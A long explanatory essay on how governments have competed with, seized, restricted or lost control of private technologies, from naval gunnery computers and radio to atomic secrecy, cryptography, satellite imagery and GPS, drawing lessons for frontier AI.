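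When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by about 4 to 6%, depending on the version of the paper. If the government spends $1 billion in an industry and companies spend $3 billion, a 5% rise means that an extra $100 million of public money would lead companies to add about $150 million. The number of research workers also rose, so companies were not just paying the same scientists more. Productivity rose modestly too.

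This is good evidence that public money usually attracts private money, at least when it funds defence research. The method depends on military spending not affecting companies in other ways, such as through large orders for finished weapons that also encourage research. The estimate is also an average across industries, so it does not show what companies do when a state laboratory tries to build the same product before them, or when the government keeps the results secret.

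### When each account fits

The two sides in the genome race competed because they wanted the same result, each could see how quickly the other was moving, and each had the money to go faster. Being first brought prestige and, for Celera, a period in which it had something to sell. In most defence research, by contrast, the government pays a company to develop an aircraft or a radar, so progress by one side makes the other side's work easier.

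The same two organisations can both compete and cooperate. KMS competed with the national laboratories for a result and for ownership, then supplied the government programme. Celera and the public project competed to finish first while sharing machines, and Celera also used the public project's data, though data did not flow the other way.

The US government and AI companies mostly complement each other in building models. The companies train the models, cloud firms run them in secure data centres, and agencies contribute money and perhaps classified data. If the findings on defence research also apply to AI, government contracts may well lead the companies to spend more of their own money on it. The contracts may also steer the companies towards military uses, an effect the study did not try to measure.

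Private firms and the state come closer to racing in how they use the models, especially to find software flaws. The National Security Agency loses its advantage in finding flaws fastest when a competitor releases a similar model to everyone. A government in that position has reason to seek earlier access and slower release, even if it never trains a frontier model.

China's open-weight models weaken this incentive because restricting American companies gives the agency a shorter period of exclusive access if a foreign developer is only a few months behind. They also strengthen it, since officials may want to use each new capability while the lead lasts. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the open models perform the particular task, which officials could test.

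The $9 billion request was mainly for running company models on secret networks. To compete with the companies at training models, the government would need several times as many chips and hundreds of experienced researchers, and would have to pay for both every year. If it began to do that, the companies would have reason to treat their largest customer as a competitor, and might become less willing to show it their unreleased work.

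## Private inventions that states took or locked up

KMS Fusion had to deal with a government that was both its regulator and its competitor, and eventually its main customer. Inventors in naval gunnery and radio had faced the same difficulty decades earlier, and atomic energy law made it permanent for anyone working on nuclear weapons or their fuel.

### Pollen and Isherwood's gunnery computer

In 1900 Arthur Pollen, the managing director of a company that made typesetting machines, saw how badly British warships shot during gunnery practice in the Mediterranean. He had no formal scientific education or practical experience of the navy, according to the Churchill Archives Centre. He and a designer at the company, Harold Isherwood, spent more than a decade on the problem. The historian Katherine Epstein describes what happened to their work in *Analog Superpowers* (2024).

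A shell might take 20 seconds to reach a distant battleship. At 20 knots the battleship moves about 200 metres in that time, roughly its own length, so gunners have to aim at where it will be. They need to know its range (distance) and bearing (direction), and how fast each is changing.

The rates at which range and bearing change depend on each other. Suppose the target moves at speed v relative to the firing ship, at an angle θ to the line between them. The range R then changes at v cos θ, and the bearing changes at (v sin θ)/R. As the bearing changes, θ changes too, so both rates change even when both ships hold their course and speed.

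Pollen and Isherwood's computer, the Argo Clock, solved these equations continuously with moving parts. Its integrators, mechanical devices that add up a changing rate over time, fed the range and bearing into each other's calculations. Gyroscopes corrected for the firing ship's swinging, and the wider system sent the results to the gunners. Temple University's *Analog Superpowers* (2025), an abstract of a talk by Epstein, describes it as decades ahead of its time and says contemporaries thought of it as a form of artificial intelligence.

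After unsuccessful trials in 1905 and 1906, the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, commissioned Pollen to develop his ideas under a contract that gave it a monopoly and bound him to secrecy. But it later chose a system by Frederic Dreyer, a naval officer who had seen Pollen's work, and broke off relations with the inventors. Pollen began selling to foreign navies and won orders from Russia and Austria-Hungary in 1913 and 1914. Oh's (2025) review of *Analog Superpowers* describes how the Admiralty tried to limit such sales, and Pollen's claims for payment, by declaring knowledge of fire control a state secret.

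In *Analog Superpowers* (2024), a Hoover Institution interview about her book, Epstein compares Dreyer's system to a cheap copy of a designer handbag because it looked like Pollen's but solved an easier problem. The Admiralty never tested the two systems against each other, and she thinks it feared that Dreyer's would lose. She does not claim that Pollen's system would have won the Battle of Jutland in 1916, though Pollen came to believe it would have. Other naval historians, notably John Brooks, defend Dreyer. Oh thinks Epstein's archival evidence is a formidable challenge to them, but that the extent of the copying will remain open to debate.

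In 1925, after Pollen had failed twice, the Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors accepted part of his claim and awarded him £30,000 for his contributions to Dreyer's system. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Papers relating to the recommendation of the Royal Commission* (2005), the award was ex gratia, meaning that it did not rest on a legal right to payment. By then, in Epstein's account, the navy had concluded from the war that Dreyer's system was a dead end, and it was copying Pollen again, more competently than before.

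The US Navy obtained its version of the British system through contractors. Oh summarises Epstein's evidence that naval officers passed intelligence about the system to Sperry Gyroscope and Ford Instrument and told them which ideas to copy. Slides from a talk on *Analog Superpowers* by Epstein (2025) include a letter of 30 April 1918 in which Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, promised to indemnify Ford Instrument against the cost of a lawsuit. The Navy made similar promises to radio manufacturers during the war, so the letter alone does not prove that the Navy knew it was copying. Epstein's "smoking gun" is an internal Navy memorandum written three days later.

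Pollen and Isherwood sued the US government in the Court of Claims, and later sued Ford Instrument too. American law allowed patent owners to seek compensation when the government used their inventions, but they first had to prove what it had used. The Navy refused to describe its devices. In 1937 the court held that neither a naval officer nor a contractor's employee had to reveal military secrets, even in peacetime, and it declined to order a closed hearing. Chief Justice Booth agreed that patents were property, which the government could not take without compensation. But he treated the dispute as a matter of evidence, which the inventors were free to find elsewhere, and presumed that officials would use their privilege in good faith.

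The suit against the contractor also failed, and Pollen died in 1937, before either of the final rulings. In *Pollen v. Ford Instrument Co*, Judge Galston (1939) reasoned that the Navy had bound the company to such strict secrecy that the government was in effect making the devices itself. The patents had also expired, so he could not have ordered the company to stop. In *Pollen v. United States* (1943), the United States Court of Claims dismissed the remaining suit because the inventors had not shown which devices the government made or used in the relevant years. It never decided whether the patents were valid or whether the Navy had infringed them.

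Secrecy had a real military purpose, since American warships used the devices, but it also seems to have served the Navy's legal interests. Epstein's slides quote the diary of Henry Tizard, who led a British scientific mission to Washington in September 1940. An American admiral told Tizard that the Navy was reluctant to share the Ford device with Britain, and that another admiral, William Furlong, feared people might later accuse the British of passing details to the inventors for their lawsuit. Furlong had sworn a statement supporting the Navy's secrecy claim the year before. The diary reports his view at second hand, but that view is hard to reconcile with the good faith that Booth had presumed.

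Oh reads the book as arguing that these legal doctrines did more to build the national security state than the copying itself did. The Supreme Court cited the Ford Instrument ruling in *United States v. Reynolds*, the 1953 case that established the modern state secrets privilege. Because the privilege lets the government withhold evidence, it can keep the government from ever having to pay compensation that it owes in principle.

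### The Navy's attempt to own radio

The US Navy tried to own the radio industry outright. By 1912 the only important American radio company left was a subsidiary of British Marconi. Britain already dominated undersea telegraph cables, and American officials did not want it to dominate radio too. Howeth (1963), a retired captain writing the Navy's history, tells the story from the Navy's side in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*.

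Under the U.S. radio act of 1912, every station's licence already carried the condition that, in war, public peril or disaster, the president could close the station or let a government department use it, with just compensation to the owner. President Wilson relied on that act in *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), issued on 6 April, the day the United States entered the First World War. The Navy took over the next day.

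Since December 1916, Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, had been asking Congress to have the government buy every commercial radio station within two years. A week before the takeover, in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), he again recommended buying stations and running them in peace as well as war. Congress had not acted, so he used wartime money to buy the coastal stations of American Marconi and the Federal Telegraph Company. The magazine Radio Broadcast noted that this gave the government practically every shore station on American territory except Marconi's high-power transoceanic stations.

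Daniels returned to Congress in December 1918 to ask it to make the monopoly permanent, arguing that private stations caused interference and duplicated one another's work, and that the Navy had built a good system during the war. His purchases had annoyed the committee, and Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of spending public money on stations after the committee had refused to approve a purchase bill. American Marconi led a well-organised opposition, and engineers had warned since 1916 that government control would discourage invention. The company's magazine argued that a government able to compete with inventors or confiscate their work would destroy the market for it, much as Thierer now argues about AI.

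On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill. Howeth gives much of the credit to the Republicans, who favoured private industry and had won both houses of Congress in November. But the new Congress had not yet met, and Democrats still led the committee, so party politics cannot fully explain the decision. The fighting was over, and Daniels was asking members to make an emergency measure permanent after already bypassing them once. Congress also returned telephones to their owners in 1919, after a year of federal control (Janson and Yoo, *The Wires Go to War*). On 1 March 1920 the government returned the radio stations that the Navy had taken but not bought.

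### General Electric's alternator and the founding of RCA

While Daniels was still pressing for ownership, his officers found another way to keep British Marconi out. General Electric had spent more than $1 million on the Alexanderson alternator, a large spinning generator that produced powerful continuous radio waves. It was then the best equipment for sending messages across an ocean. According to Howeth (1963) in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, British Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters and exclusive use of the technology, then offered another $1 million towards development costs.

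In April 1919 Roosevelt asked General Electric to consult the Navy before making any deal with Marconi. Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met the company's directors in New York, appealed to their patriotism, and told Owen Young, who was handling the sale, that President Wilson was interested in it. Accounts of exactly what Wilson had said came out only years later, after he and Bullard had died. The directors voted to end the talks with Marconi.

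Howeth mentions no legal order against the sale. General Electric sold a great deal to the government and wanted to stay on good terms with it, which may have been enough to stop the sale. The company now had an expensive machine and no buyer, so Young went to Washington to ask the officers what to do with it. They suggested that General Electric start its own international radio service.

The officers helped draft an agreement in which the Navy would urge Congress to give the new company a monopoly on long-distance radio. Daniels would not sign it without consulting the cabinet and Congress, and General Electric went ahead without a charter. It bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi. The directors in London sold partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign ownership. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October 1919 and took over American Marconi's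 business and staff, most of whom saw no change except their employer's name.

The government owned none of RCA, but the company's rules gave the Navy much of what it wanted. Every director and officer had to be an American citizen, and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of the shares. RCA also invited the president to name a naval officer to present the government's views at board meetings. Bullard, the officer named, attended 29 of the first 32. This was what is now called soft nationalisation, except that General Electric itself wrote the limits into RCA's articles.

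The arrangement achieved the Navy's main aim, since RCA had a near monopoly on American long-distance radio and British Marconi was out of the market. But the Navy's influence soon faded. Within 30 months Young said he knew of no government department that could speak with authority on radio, and in 1930 the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against RCA and its corporate owners.

### Atomic energy and knowledge that is "born secret"

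The state had a much stronger claim to atomic energy than to radio, because it had paid for nearly all the work. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants for the Manhattan Project under government contract. A few of the underlying ideas were private, however. In 1934 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome discovered that slowing neutrons made them much better at causing nuclear reactions, and patented the process. The US government used it to make plutonium during the war. The inventors had to press for payment for years before settling for $300,000 in 1953.

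The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of the whole field. The commission owned all fissile material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons, and Congress revoked existing patents of that kind in return for compensation. This was nationalisation in the strict sense, although most of what the state took over was its own work.

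The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, cited in Physics World, this could include an idea from anyone, anywhere. People call such knowledge "born secret" because no official has to classify it. The rule later affected KMS Fusion. It is broader than the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which officials issue secrecy orders for individual patent applications.

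Epstein traces this reasoning back to the Admiralty's treatment of Pollen. The two cases are similar in that officials claimed control over knowledge a private person had produced, but it is less clear that one led to the other. Congress was legislating a year after Hiroshima, and the atomic bomb was a more obvious reason to want secrecy than a dispute over gunnery patents.

The complete monopoly lasted eight years. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let companies own and run nuclear reactors under licence, and allowed more of them to see the secret information they needed. President Eisenhower wanted an American civilian nuclear industry, partly because Britain and the Soviet Union were building reactors of their own. Congress ended the monopoly in stages. Companies could not own the fuel until 1964, and the government ran the country's uranium enrichment business until selling it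 in 1998. Information about weapons stayed secret throughout.

Whether the government can enforce "born secret" against the press is still uncertain. In 1979 Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance or access to Restricted Data, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive* magazine. The government won a temporary court order blocking his article, then dropped the case after others published similar information. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes how the dispute showed that the rule protects little if an outsider can rediscover the secret. Because the government withdrew, no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

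### SILEX, a private invention classified in 2001

The United States has since applied the rule to an invention from another country. In the 1990s an Australian company, Silex Systems, developed a way to use lasers to raise the proportion of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, while most power reactors need about 3 to 5% and bombs usually need around 90%. The lasers use a wavelength that excites gas molecules containing uranium-235 more than those containing the more common uranium-238, so that equipment can separate the two. A laser plant might be smaller than a conventional one and use less electricity, which would make a secret weapons programme harder to detect.

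Silex needed money and customers, and found both in the United States. From 1996 it worked with USEC, the company that was taking over the US government's enrichment business. In 1999 the American and Australian governments signed an agreement allowing the technology to move between the two countries under security controls. In June 2001 the US Department of Energy classified details of the process as Restricted Data, although a private company had developed it. The department could not have used the ordinary rules for classified documents, because they apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

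The department left Silex its rights to the invention. After USEC pulled out in 2003, Silex licensed the process to General Electric. In 2012 the US nuclear regulator approved a commercial plant in North Carolina. General Electric and its partner Hitachi then left the project, and in 2021 Silex and the Canadian uranium company Cameco bought their shares in the venture. By then, 20 years after the classification, there was still no commercial plant.

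Secrecy probably made it harder to recruit engineers and explain the technology to investors, but demand for enriched uranium also fell after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Silex had also accepted the controls in order to enter the American market. Pollen had signed a secrecy agreement for a similar reason, but the Admiralty then adopted a rival system that drew on his work, whereas Silex could still license its process and earn money from it.

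### How war, weapons and ownership compare

Every case involved a war or a weapon, but states also acted when they were not fighting. The Navy blocked the alternator sale five months after the armistice because it was concerned about who would control communications in the next war. The Department of Energy classified SILEX in peacetime because someone might use it to make a weapon. Concern about future use was enough in both cases, and the US government already has such a concern about frontier AI, since it defines covered frontier models by their hacking ability.

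Outright government ownership was rarer, and much of it was temporary. The US Navy kept the coastal radio stations it had bought, but Congress refused to let it take over the radio industry. The US government's monopoly on fissile material lasted 18 years, and the government had paid for most of the material it covered at the start. The British and US navies never owned Pollen's company and didn't need to, because they could get working gunnery computers from Dreyer and Ford.

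Secrecy lasted much longer than ownership. The Navy was still refusing to describe its devices after Pollen's patents had expired, and the Restricted Data rules remain in force after 80 years. The owner of a seized radio station knows exactly what to ask for, though returning it means the government must give up something it was using. Keeping a file closed takes officials little effort, and the people who might object often do not know what is in it.

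These cases are evidence of what governments can do when they care enough about an invention, but they can't show how often governments do it. Historians know about Pollen because he sued, and about the alternator because the Navy was proud of stopping the sale. Inventors who agreed on a price with a government and were satisfied gave historians much less to write about.

Pollen's position was also weak because only navies buy battleship gunnery computers. Once his own navy had turned him down, he could sell only to foreign ones, which made him look disloyal. Silex also had few potential customers, all of them closely supervised by governments. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to hundreds of millions of people, so they can survive losing a government contract. Wide sales also make secrecy less useful, so officials who want to keep an AI capability secret, as they did with SILEX, will have to act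 before the company releases the model.

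## State leads that were lost to commerce

American or British agencies had capabilities in cryptography, satellite photography and navigation years before the public did. Outsiders later matched these capabilities or found ways around the limits on them, and officials usually kept trying to control the technology for some time afterwards.

### Public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. The same key scrambled and unscrambled the messages, so anyone who stole it could read them all. Armies had to print keys, guard them and deliver them to every unit, and a bank could not send a coded message to a stranger.

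Public-key encryption removes the need to deliver a secret key. Each person has two keys, publishing one and keeping the other private. Anybody can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key will unscramble it. As *Non-secret encryption* explains, this depends on a "trapdoor" function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse without an extra piece of information.

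In the best-known version, RSA, the extra information is a pair of prime numbers. Suppose the recipient picks 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with the number 3. To send the message 7, the sender works out 7³ = 343, divides it by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient raises 13 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7, the original message. The recipient uses the primes to find the private number 27, which works because 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Anyone can split 55 into 5 and 11, but nobody is known to have split the product of two well-chosen primes of 300 digits each.

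James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method close to RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon added a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ told the National Security Agency (NSA) but not the public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT produced RSA in 1977. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ's lead was about six years for the idea and four for a working method.

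GCHQ kept its discovery secret for another 20 years, until a few weeks after Ellis died. In December 1997 it began to release six papers from 1970 to 1987, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead. Digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, appear to have come from the public researchers, who were thinking about business between strangers rather than soldiers under one command. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* argues that GCHQ never thought of signatures. It also argues that GCHQ did not see its method as a solution to key management, but this is probably wrong, since a history published by O'Reilly describes GCHQ's motives as the same as Diffie and Hellman's.

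### A code-breaking method that IBM kept quiet

A second secret like the British one lasted much longer, and this time a private company helped to keep it. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it in 1977 for unclassified data, and banks then used it widely. Critics complained that its 56-bit key was too short. They also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher's central tables, because nobody would explain how IBM had chosen them.

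Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has a cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences turn up slightly more often than they would by chance, which gives clues about the key. DES resisted this surprisingly well. Breaking the full cipher took about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, and small changes to its suspicious tables would have made it much weaker.

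Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had built DES to withstand it. The NSA also knew about it, and IBM agreed after talking to the agency to keep it secret, because explaining the design would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. The secrecy left users of weaker ciphers exposed, which the NSA may have counted as an advantage because it reads foreign messages.

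This lead lasted about 16 years, probably because so few academics were trying to break ciphers in 1974. Academics needed a good published cipher to practise on, and the government provided one by making DES a public standard. This helped to train the people who later caught up with the government.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The NSA first responded to public research on cryptography by trying to stop some of it. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' society that publishing such work might break arms export rules. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months while its lawyers considered the question.

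In April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, issued secrecy orders on two inventions. One was an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. The other was a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle hoped to sell to the public. Both men went to the press, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

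Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then asked universities to talk. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send their drafts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold something, and they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA objected to only a small share of the papers it saw.

Voluntary review came to matter less each year, though nobody formally abolished it. The NSA could not punish people who ignored it. Researchers began holding regular conferences in California in 1981 and in Europe soon afterwards, and those who worked abroad had no reason to send drafts to an American agency. In January 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on a method for proving identity devised by three scientists at Israel's Weizmann Institute. The scientists had already described it at conferences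 in several countries, and officials withdrew the order within days.

In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox to hold back a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Review before publication can delay a result only if nearly everyone who could reach it takes part, and by 1989 many of those people did not. The voluntary review of American AI models in 2026 should be easier to sustain because it involves only a handful of companies, but it does not cover Chinese developers.

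### The Clipper chip and export limits

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public strong encryption through the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, which would release their halves to police who had legal authority to listen in. Companies could choose whether to use the chip.

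Each Clipper call carried a block of data identifying the chip whose key the police needed to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, showed that users could forge this block and keep the government from listening while the encryption still worked. The receiving chip checked the block with only a 16-bit checksum, so a forger needed about 65,000 guesses on average, which took less than an hour. Few private customers bought Clipper phones anyway. Foreign buyers had reason to avoid a phone whose keys the US government could obtain, and since 1991 anyone had been able to get strong encryption without a spare key from Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP.

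Export limits lasted longer because American companies couldn't ignore them. In the mid-1990s the government readily approved mass-market software for export only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer, so Netscape offered its web browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from the export version in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 ordinary workstations.

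The export rules made American products worse without keeping strong encryption from foreigners, who could write their own or download somebody else's. In 1996 the administration moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. In January 2000 it let companies export most retail products, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. That October the government picked a replacement for DES through an open international competition. Two Belgians won, and in 2003 the NSA approved their cipher for protecting top-secret American documents.

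### Satellite images and the power to halt sales

The US government lost its lead in satellite photography to foreign as well as American suppliers. In 1986 France began selling images with a resolution of 10 metres, meaning that each dot in the picture covered 10 metres of ground. By 1992 Russia was selling images with a resolution of about 2 metres. Congress passed a law that year for licensing private American satellites, and the licences limited how sharp the images on sale could be. The limit was half a metre for years, until the Commerce Department relaxed it to a quarter of a metre in 2014.

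The licences also gave the government "shutter control", the power to order a company during a crisis to stop collecting or selling images of an area. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that no government has formally used it. Simpson writes in *Coverage of Terrorism* that some broadcasters had promised to fight the first use in court as censorship.

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, a satellite owned by the Colorado company Space Imaging. Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan at a resolution of 1 metre. *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone* (Lumpkin, 2001) reported that the contract began on 7 October, the first day of the bombing. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, put the price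 at more than $1.9 million and said the terms barred the company from selling or giving the images to anyone else. The Pentagon also paid $20 for each square kilometre it wanted. At that rate, photographing the whole of Afghanistan once would have cost about $13 million more.

UPI (2001) called the Pentagon's purchase of the images "checkbook shutter control". The deal kept the images from other buyers, as a government order would have, but left no order for anyone to challenge. The Pentagon extended it until at least 5 January 2002. Simpson relays a claim by the Guardian journalist Duncan Campbell that officials made the deal on 10 October, soon after news organisations had tried to buy images of a place where bombs had reportedly killed many civilians, and then backdated it. The purchase worked because one American company had the best images. The French company Spot also withheld its images,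 and an Israeli-backed company sold less detailed ones about two weeks after taking them.

By 2020 no government could have bought all the satellite imagery on the market. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) counted 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006. NOAA, which issues the American licences, estimated that more than 250 foreign systems had been launched or planned since then. American companies could not sell radar images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres, so relaxing the American limit to 0.24 metres would only have let American companies match those competitors.

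NOAA therefore stopped sorting satellites by how dangerous their pictures might be and began sorting them by who else sold the same thing:

| Tier | Who can supply similar data | What the government can require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside American licensing, such as foreign companies | Only the legal minimum, with no shutter control |
| 2 | Only American licence holders | Obedience to shutter control |
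| 3 | Nobody else | Shutter control, plus temporary conditions that normally last no more than three years |

A satellite can move to Tier 1 as soon as a foreign competitor catches up. Tier 3's temporary conditions are meant to give the armed forces time to adapt, for instance by learning to hide equipment from a new kind of sensor. The Space Review called the rule a surprising turn in favour of the industry. In issuing it, the government also admitted that restricting American companies protects little once foreigners sell the same images.

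### Commercial images of the Iran war

Six years later the government obtained a larger restriction than any under the old rules. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. On 6 March Planet Labs, a Californian company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. The next week it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. Planet insisted at this stage that the decision was its own, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

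On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the region indefinitely, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet stopped normal access to all images it had taken there since 9 March and released some case by case. Its competitor Vantor also restricted access, but told CJR that it had received no explicit request from Washington and was following its own policies.

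The restriction has been only partly lifted. In early July Planet restored images of almost 800 sites in Iran, but limits remained for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026). SatNews (2026) exaggerated in calling this the end of the restrictions across the Middle East. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the restrictions still covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon in November. The House Intelligence Committee had also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. On 2 December the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported that companies were still limiting access.

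Officials wanted to stop Iran from using the images to target American forces. A short delay could help because ships and aircraft move. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that two weeks was long enough to solve the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite ban would solve it. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies. Iran had its own images and reportedly received others from China. On 8 May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying them.

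The restriction on commercial satellite images hurt journalists more than it hurt Iran. Earlier images had helped them show that an American strike had probably hit a school, and that damage to American bases was worse than the administration had admitted. The Washington Post later found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, but it had to rely partly on pictures released by Iran, which it checked against older Planet images and images from a European public satellite. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, quoted in Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*, thought the restriction affected the American public's understanding more than it affected the battlefield. Critics suspect that limiting public understanding was the purpose, but the evidence for that motive is much weaker than the evidence for the effect.

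Washington did not need a legal order because it was the companies' best customer. The news site MigNews, citing the New York Times, reports that US defence and intelligence agencies provide up to 59% of some operators' revenue. The 2020 rule exempts Tier 1 satellites from shutter control, so officials might not have been able to order every company to comply. By asking instead, they avoided testing their legal authority. Foreign competition had removed much of the military reason for a restriction, but the government could still obtain one. In the long run, the restriction may drive customers to foreign suppliers. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher quoted in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026), says Iran can get what it wants from Chinese satellites, and other customers can make the same switch.

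### The degraded GPS signal

The US military kept control of the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites but failed to keep their accuracy to itself. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time radio signals take to reach it from several satellites. The Pentagon had planned a precise signal for its own forces and a crude one for everybody else, but in early tests the crude signal was accurate to within about 30 metres.

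From 1990 the Pentagon made the civilian GPS signal less accurate by adding small errors to the satellites' clocks, a policy it called selective availability. The signal travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so tiny clock errors could put civilian users' positions off by as much as 100 metres. The Pentagon had to switch the errors off within months because it was preparing for the Gulf War without enough military receivers, and its soldiers were using civilian ones. It switched the errors on again in 1991.

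Civilian engineers found that they could cancel the errors. They set up a receiver station at a precisely known position and compared its measured distance to each satellite with the true distance. If a satellite seemed 60 metres too far away, it would seem too far by about the same amount to a nearby ship, so the station broadcast a correction and the ship subtracted it. This technique, differential GPS, cut errors to a few metres. By the mid-1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting free corrections along the coast, so one part of the government was spending money to remove errors that another part had introduced.

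President Clinton announced in 1996 that the degradation of the civilian GPS signal would end within ten years, and he ended it on 1 May 2000. Errors for ordinary users fell to 10 or 20 metres overnight. By then the military had shown that it could jam the civilian signal in a particular region, and it kept its own encrypted signals, which are harder to jam or fake. No company had built a competing set of satellites, so the private sector had not reached parity in the usual sense. But the policy had become pointless because users could buy a cheap correction, so the government gave up only the part of its advantage that it had already lost.

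### Whether the state always takes charge in the end

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the security uses of every dual-use technology that materially changed the power of states, wherever it came from, and that they will do the same with AI. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography.

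The law can mean two things, and it does much better on one of them than on the other.

| Technology | Authority over the government's own secret uses | Authority over other people's uses |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Complete | No private owners, but eight other states have them |
| Internet | Separate classified networks | Foreign armies and spies use the public network |
| Encryption | The NSA approves products for secret data | Strong ciphers are free almost everywhere |
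| Satellite images | Spy satellites and priority contracts | Washington can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones |
| GPS | Encrypted military signals | Anyone can use the open signal unless somebody jams it |

Grogan is right if he means that a government decides which tools its own soldiers and spies may use, but this is equally true of ordinary equipment such as lorries. His better point is that agencies often build a separate classified version of a public technology, as they did with the internet, and may well do so with AI. If he means that a government can control how others use a technology for war or spying, he is wrong about everything in the table except nuclear weapons, and American authority over those ends at the border.

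Grogan's account of cryptography is also unreliable. He writes that it was developed commercially and then faced demands for mandatory key escrow, in which the government would hold spare keys. But GCHQ and university researchers invented public-key encryption, and IBM designed DES with the NSA's help. The Clipper chip was voluntary for private users, and a 1997 proposal in Congress to make spare keys compulsory never became law. Grogan also says that the technology spread beyond regulators' reach, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that has no exceptions.

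Grogan has also chosen technologies over which governments asserted authority early or loudly. Small consumer drones would be a harder test of his argument. Both armies in Ukraine have used Chinese hobby drones in large numbers since 2022, although DJI, the largest manufacturer, stopped selling to either country and said it did not want its products used in war. China restricted some drone exports in 2023, which partly supports his argument, but the drones had already changed how both armies fought.

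### Secrets that nobody has discovered

The known cases of governments losing their lead are also a biased sample. Historians know about GCHQ's work because academics found the same thing and GCHQ later chose to claim credit. If nobody outside had rediscovered it, the papers might still be secret. Agencies also tend to release secrets that flatter them. GCHQ published two of Ellis's 1970 papers alongside its director's speech about encryption, and The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* suggested that it wanted to remind people of its credentials. A count of known cases will therefore make government leads look shorter and less useful than they are.

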